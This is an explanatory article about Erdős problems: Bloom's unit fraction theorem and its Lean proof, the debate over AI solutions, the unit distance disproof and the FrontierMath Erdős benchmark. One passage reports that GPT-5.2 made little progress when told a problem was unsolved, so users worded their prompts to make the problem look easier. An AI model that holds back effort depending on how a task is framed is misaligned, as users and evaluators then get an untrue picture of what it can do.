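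If there are two candidates, Bloom can choose one and keep only the members of A that divide it, so that at least a third of the sum of the reciprocals remains. The remaining prime powers have at most two thirds of the weight, so there can be only one candidate.

Because of this loss, Bloom looks for a group whose reciprocals add up to 1/d instead of 1. If the reciprocals total just under 2 and two thirds of that disappears, the rest can't add up to 1. A group adding up to 1/4 is still possible, but only if 4 divides the lowest common multiple of the remaining members. Bloom can't control which members remain, so he requires beforehand that every member have two suitable small divisors, more than a factor of four apart. This makes a smaller target available after the loss.

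Croot had limited how many members of the whole set could lack a multiple in the interval. Bloom instead set a separate limit for each prime power, which raised the largest permitted prime power from about n^(1/4) to nearly n.

The method also gives a quantitative theorem. A set of numbers up to N contains a group adding up to 1 if its reciprocals total at least

C × (log log log N/log log N) × log N.

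The reciprocals of the integers from 1 to N add up to about log N, so the share of this total that the set needs tends to zero as N grows. When C = 1 and log log N = 100, the share is 4.6 per cent.

### Checking the proof in Lean

Bloom began rewriting the proof in Lean in January 2022 with Bhavik Mehta, a mathematician at Cambridge who had first learnt some of the necessary number theory from a course Bloom taught there. Bloom knew no Lean when they started. In *Density conjecture on unit fractions*, posted on the Lean community's forum, Mehta (2022) reported that Bloom had written most of the formal statements closest to the main theorem, and later that Bloom had done "a huge portion" of the formalisation.

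They started with a blueprint, a longer version of the paper that fills in steps mathematicians normally omit. In *Unit Fractions*, Bloom promised to include everything needed for the Lean proof, "no more and no less". A diagram showed which results depended on which others, so they could see what was left to do. Writing the blueprint required no knowledge of Lean.

Bloom and Mehta finished formalising the main theorem on 12 June, before the journal's referee had reported on the paper, and the quantitative theorem in July. The formal proof is 9,255 lines long, in five files, not counting several classical results about primes that they also had to formalise. According to their appendix to Bloom's paper, it was the first formalised solution to a long-standing Erdős problem and the first formal proof to use the circle method.

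The argument stayed much the same, but they split it into smaller claims and reorganised some of the proofs. They replaced the paper's instruction to keep removing numbers until a condition holds with induction, which is easier to check in Lean. The most tedious work was proving things that mathematicians consider obvious. One was essentially the claim that 3 log log N is smaller than (log N)^(1/10100) for all sufficiently large N, which here means that log log N must exceed about 130,000. In the appendix, they mention no error in the original argument.

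Lean confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people have to check that its formal statement means what they intended. If n is a whole number, Lean by default rounds 1/n down to a whole number, which gives 0 for every n above 1. A theorem written that way would be false. It would fail for the even numbers, for example, because their reciprocals would all be 0. Bloom and Mehta therefore had to specify that 1/n is a fraction. People must also check their definition of upper density. Both checks are fairly easy because the theorem is simple to state.

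The checking program can also contain mistakes. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that made Lean 4 accept an invalid short proof of that theorem. Bloom and Mehta used Lean 3, an earlier version.

A journal can't learn from a computer check whether a result is interesting or new. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) cites the mathematician de Bruijn's view that referees could concentrate on those questions once a computer had checked the proof. Bloom's referee also helped make his paper easier to follow by suggesting a longer explanation of the main proposition.

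### Publication and later results

Bloom submitted the paper to the *Journal of the European Mathematical Society* in February 2022 and a revised version in June 2023. The journal published it online in 2024 and in a 2025 issue, about three years after the Lean proof was complete.

By then, Liu and Sawhney (2024) had refined Croot's and Bloom's techniques in *On further questions regarding unit fractions* to show that a smaller reciprocal total, (log N)^(4/5+o(1)), is enough. Bloom had doubted that the methods in his paper could by themselves replace log N with a smaller power of it.

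Carl Pomerance had observed that a set of numbers up to N can have reciprocals totalling at least c(log log N)² without containing any group whose reciprocals add up to one. He used numbers smaller than about p log p, where p is the number's largest prime factor, because p can cancel from the denominator of the sum only if the group includes a multiple of p at least that large. Bloom suspects that the true threshold is closer to Pomerance's bound, and that a total of any fixed positive power of log N would guarantee such a group for large N. If log log N is 100 and one ignores constants and the o(1), Bloom's theorem requires a total of about 10^42 and Liu and Sawhney's about 5 × 10^34, while Pomerance's sets have a total of 10,000.

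OpenAI's October 2026 release included a paper on three other questions that Erdős and Graham had asked about unit fractions. Bloom and van Doorn (2026), in *Optimal bounds for the length and number of unit fraction representations*, rewrote and simplified its proofs. One question, Problem 304, asks how few different unit fractions one needs to write a fraction a/b between 0 and 1. For 641/796, always subtracting the largest possible unit fraction takes 13 steps and ends with a denominator of 1,348 digits. But five are enough:

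641/796 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20 + 1/199 + 1/3980.

The new theorem is that a constant times log log b terms is always enough, which matches Erdős's lower bound apart from the constant. Earlier proofs used numbers such as 12, whose divisors can be added to make every smaller number. Since 5 = 4 + 1, 5/12 = 1/3 + 1/12. The new proof also allows fractions in the sum, as long as their numerators divide the chosen number n. If u divides n, then u/w divided by n is still a unit fraction, with denominator wn/u. This greatly reduces the number of terms. Bloom and van Doorn called the idea behind this step "both new and delightful".

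The other two results concern ways of writing 1 as a sum of k different unit fractions. There is one way with three fractions, six with four and 72 with five. The new proof shows that this number grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially with k (Problem 148). The smallest denominator above 1 that never appears in such a sum also grows doubly exponentially (Problem 293).

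Lean had already checked all three proofs, but Bloom and van Doorn found OpenAI's paper hard to read and full of unnecessary material that hid the new ideas. They used ChatGPT early on to help explain the proofs, then wrote their own paper without it.

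## Judging whether an AI has solved an Erdős problem

When someone posts an AI's proof under a problem on Bloom's website, readers have to check whether the proof is correct, whether it answers the question Erdős meant to ask, and whether anybody had already solved the problem. They also have to judge how much the result matters, because a proof can pass all three checks and still be of little interest.

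### What "open" means

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site. He had recently begun using ChatGPT to check the literature, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. When he typed in one of the problems, ChatGPT gave him a reference. He contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from an academic post to work at OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

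Sellke announced that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found papers he didn't know about (quoted in eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). Weil deleted his post.

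Bloom labels a problem "open" when he is personally "unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted in Ha, 2025, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*). The researchers' own paper, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with Bloom's view of what GPT-5 had done. It puts the first of Sawhney and Sellke's two reports on Erdős problems in a chapter called "Deep literature search".

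Such searches are useful because they save people from working on problems that are already solved. In the months after October, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column, and Scientific American reports that most of this help was literature search. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind published the results of running its Gemini model on 700 problems labelled "open". The team had solved four and found old solutions to nine more.

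Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, learnt how easily an old solution can be missed. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI proof of problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

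By 4 January Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and Aristotle, an AI tool made by the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. This time a forum user called KoishiChan searched the literature and Terence Tao found further related papers, but nobody found an earlier solution. Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system", but Barreto and Price had chosen the problem and worked out how to prompt the model. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was.

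### Which question the proof answers

Aristotle had already produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in November 2025. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread Nguyễn began on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that before anyone got excited, somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the Lean statement was the right one. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one place. But Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

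The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of a few fixed bases, using each power at most once. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 100 = 81 + 16 + 3. In the easier version each base also supplies a 1, so the available powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Each number in this list is at most one more than the sum of those before it. Brown's criterion, a known result, then implies that every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. The harder version excludes the smallest powers, including the 1s, so the criterion doesn't apply.

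Tao's explanation, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, was that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three others, and the easier one from two little-known problem collections he published alone in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the question, though he called this pure speculation.

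Bloom compared the solution to those of mathematical competition problems, which AI could already solve. He also objected to the claim that the problem had been "open for 30 years", since that didn't mean anyone had seriously tried to solve it. He had added it to the site and moved on without trying to solve it himself.

Problems with several parts are also easy to miscount. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine are Lean statements from only seven numbered problems, and that the system unambiguously solved four of those. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138, so both are still open.

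### Who reads the proof

Many people who post AI proofs can't check them. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that the site was getting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages from people who had asked an AI to find the proof, check it and write it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

Price told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify his results either. He gives each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, repeats this until the argument seems to work, then relies on Barreto to find mathematicians willing to read it. In May 2026 he and Barreto became co-authors, with Tao and others, of a paper that solved problem 1196. Until that month, to Bloom's surprise, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new results, despite AI companies' interest in the site.

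A Lean proof removes most doubt about correctness, but it can be far longer than the original. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Epoch AI, the later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the original proof uses a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

### The unit distance problem

Problem 90 is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side of length 1.

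In 1946 Erdős used a square grid to get many pairs of points at distance 1. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1. Larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give n^(1+c/log log n) pairs. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

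On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1. Alon, Bloom and colleagues gave a shorter version of the proof and their opinions of it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

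If we treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, the 16 neighbours come from factorising 65. Since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), choosing one factor of each prime gives a number of length √65, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i. The model replaced the grid with number systems of higher and higher degree, in which a suitable prime splits into more and more factors. The number of choices, and therefore the number of neighbours at distance 1, grows exponentially with the degree. The number of points also grows exponentially if the numbers in each system are packed closely enough, and known theorems provide such systems. The number of neighbours is therefore a fixed power of the number of points.

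In the companion paper's worked example, the power ε is only about 6 × 10^(−38), so n needs about 1.6 × 10^37 digits before n^ε reaches 10. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

Bloom called the solution "both surprising and impressive". Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof and had returned to the problem many times. Bloom had included it in a blog post called "Top 10 Erdős Problems" on 16 April, because some people had concluded from earlier AI successes that all Erdős problems were trivial. He had expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not as soon as a month later.

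Bloom was less surprised once he learnt that the model had found a counterexample, and that the counterexample generalised Erdős's own grid. To find it, a mathematician would have had to spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant parts of class field theory, an advanced branch of number theory. Few people were likely to meet all three conditions. Bloom thinks AI often gets its most surprising results by persisting with approaches that people would dismiss.

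When he judges an AI proof, Bloom asks whether it has taught us something new about the problem. For this proof, his answer was "a moderated yes". The proof shows that deep number theory bears on such geometric questions more than people suspected, but it contains no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. He also stressed that people had significantly improved the model's proof.

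Timothy Gowers wrote in the same paper that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". He had first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Even so, he expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

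### Sets with few sums and few products

The disproof led Bloom to a result of his own. If a number may be combined with itself, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have 9 different sums of two members and 14 different products. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 have 15 sums and 9 products. In 1976 Erdős published the conjecture that no large set can have few of both. For a set A with |A| members, the larger of the two counts should be at least |A|^(2−o(1)), which is nearly as large as possible.

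Later in May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues constructed arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers with at most |A|^(2−c) sums and at most |A|^(2−c) products, for a fixed positive c (*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, 2026). They estimate that their method allows c = 0.00000087 and could give a somewhat larger value.

Bloom and his co-authors started from a known example, built by multiplying every number in an interval by each of a few powers of 2, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The resulting set has fewer sums and products than the maximum, but only by a logarithmic factor, because powers of 2 are sparse. They instead used number systems of high degree d, whose members behave like points with d coordinates. They replaced the powers of 2 with units, which are numbers whose reciprocals belong to the same system. One example is 1 + √2, whose reciprocal is √2 − 1.

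Units are much less sparse, and multiplying two units from a limited range gives another unit from a range twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. This reduces the number of products by a factor of at least 2^d. The set has at most K^d members for some constant K, so 2^d is at least a fixed power of its size, which is what a counterexample needs. The sums all lie in a box with at most C^d times as many points as the set, for some constant C, and this factor is small compared with the size of the set if the interval is long enough.

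OpenAI's disproof had inspired the four mathematicians to try number systems of high degree, though they needed much less number theory than the model had used. They tried out early ideas on GPT-5.5 Pro, which also suggested a short proof of one lemma. Otherwise they found the main ideas themselves and wrote the whole paper.

Problem 52, the whole-number case that Erdős cared about most, was still open in August 2026. The new sets don't settle it because their degree has to grow with their size. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the same construction can't give a counterexample within any one fixed number system. Disproving the conjecture for whole numbers would therefore take a different construction.

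### A test with fixed problems and a fixed budget

Bloom had criticised using his whole site as a benchmark for AI, because the problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only a small change to a well-known technique. But he considered the solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183 a "watershed moment", since these were famous problems on which mathematicians had published many partial results.

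Companies also tended to announce successes without saying how many attempts had failed. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, each obtained for less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid both difficulties. From the 652 open problems, Bloom picked the ones he thought hardest and most interesting. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty and avoided pairs in which solving one problem would immediately solve the other. He chose 65 numbered problems, which became 68 conjectures because problem 508 supplies three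 and problem 713 supplies two. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

Each conjecture is written as a Lean statement, and a model has to prove it or its negation. Volunteers and staff contributing to a Google DeepMind library had already formalised 50 of the conjectures. AI wrote the formal statements of the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. A separate program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the given statement and adds no axioms. The models have no internet access, but they can use mathematical software and 476,000 papers dated up to 2022.

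Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. At $300 each, 68 attempts cost about $20,000, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

They did not know Astra's prices during the run and assumed prices about half as high as the real ones, so the model's actual budget was larger than they intended. Astra also disproved problem 1, but doing so actually cost $405, so they left that result out of the score.

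### What GPT-6 Astra solved

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. This brought the total to five conjectures.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
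| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved. Most of the money went on failed attempts. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any, but it solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt.

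Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} all have different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set with n members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Before Astra, the best construction had a largest member of about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra proved that the largest member can be below any fixed fraction of 2^n, however small, if n is large enough, although its proof gives no indication of how large. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found it more natural to describe in terms of lattices, and he put a sketch of this version on his website.

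Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. Bloom found Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". If the graph has m lines, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to put its points in order and then choose a point joined to the first. Astra showed by induction that if the graph is missing some tree with k points, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more lines must contain the tree. The unit distance result was a counterexample, but this is a proof of a famous conjecture, the kind of result Gowers had been relieved not to see in May.

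Bloom thought that the proof of problem 571 was the hardest of the five and that people would need time to understand how it relates to earlier work. He describes his explanations on the site as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

The benchmark may underestimate the models, because a model that finds a correct argument can still run out of money while putting it into Lean. It also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, a result mathematicians often consider conclusive. The selection of problems reflects Bloom's taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, and a single new idea might solve all seven. Once solutions are public, they may enter the training data of later models, though Epoch AI can exclude those problems when it compares models.

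Erdős problems also cover only part of mathematics. Bloom told Physics World that AI "seems to do a lot better at certain types of maths than others" and that, as far as he knew, it had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. Adamczewski and Bloom add that Erdős problems test only how well AI solves problems, whereas Erdős was equally celebrated for finding them.

### The count after OpenAI's October release

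By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, and Epoch AI's benchmark page still gave that number on 23 November. OpenAI's release of 6 October had settled many of them at once. The 17 include solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts, so they don't raise Astra's score from 3 per cent to 25 per cent.

This time OpenAI said how many problems it had tried. Leech and colleagues report that the model solved 372 of about 4,000, or 9 per cent. OpenAI states that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per solution was about $1,000 to $11,000.

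The results still needed the same checks as earlier ones. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Bloom and van Doorn wrote a paper on unit fractions that month, which helped make some of the results readable.
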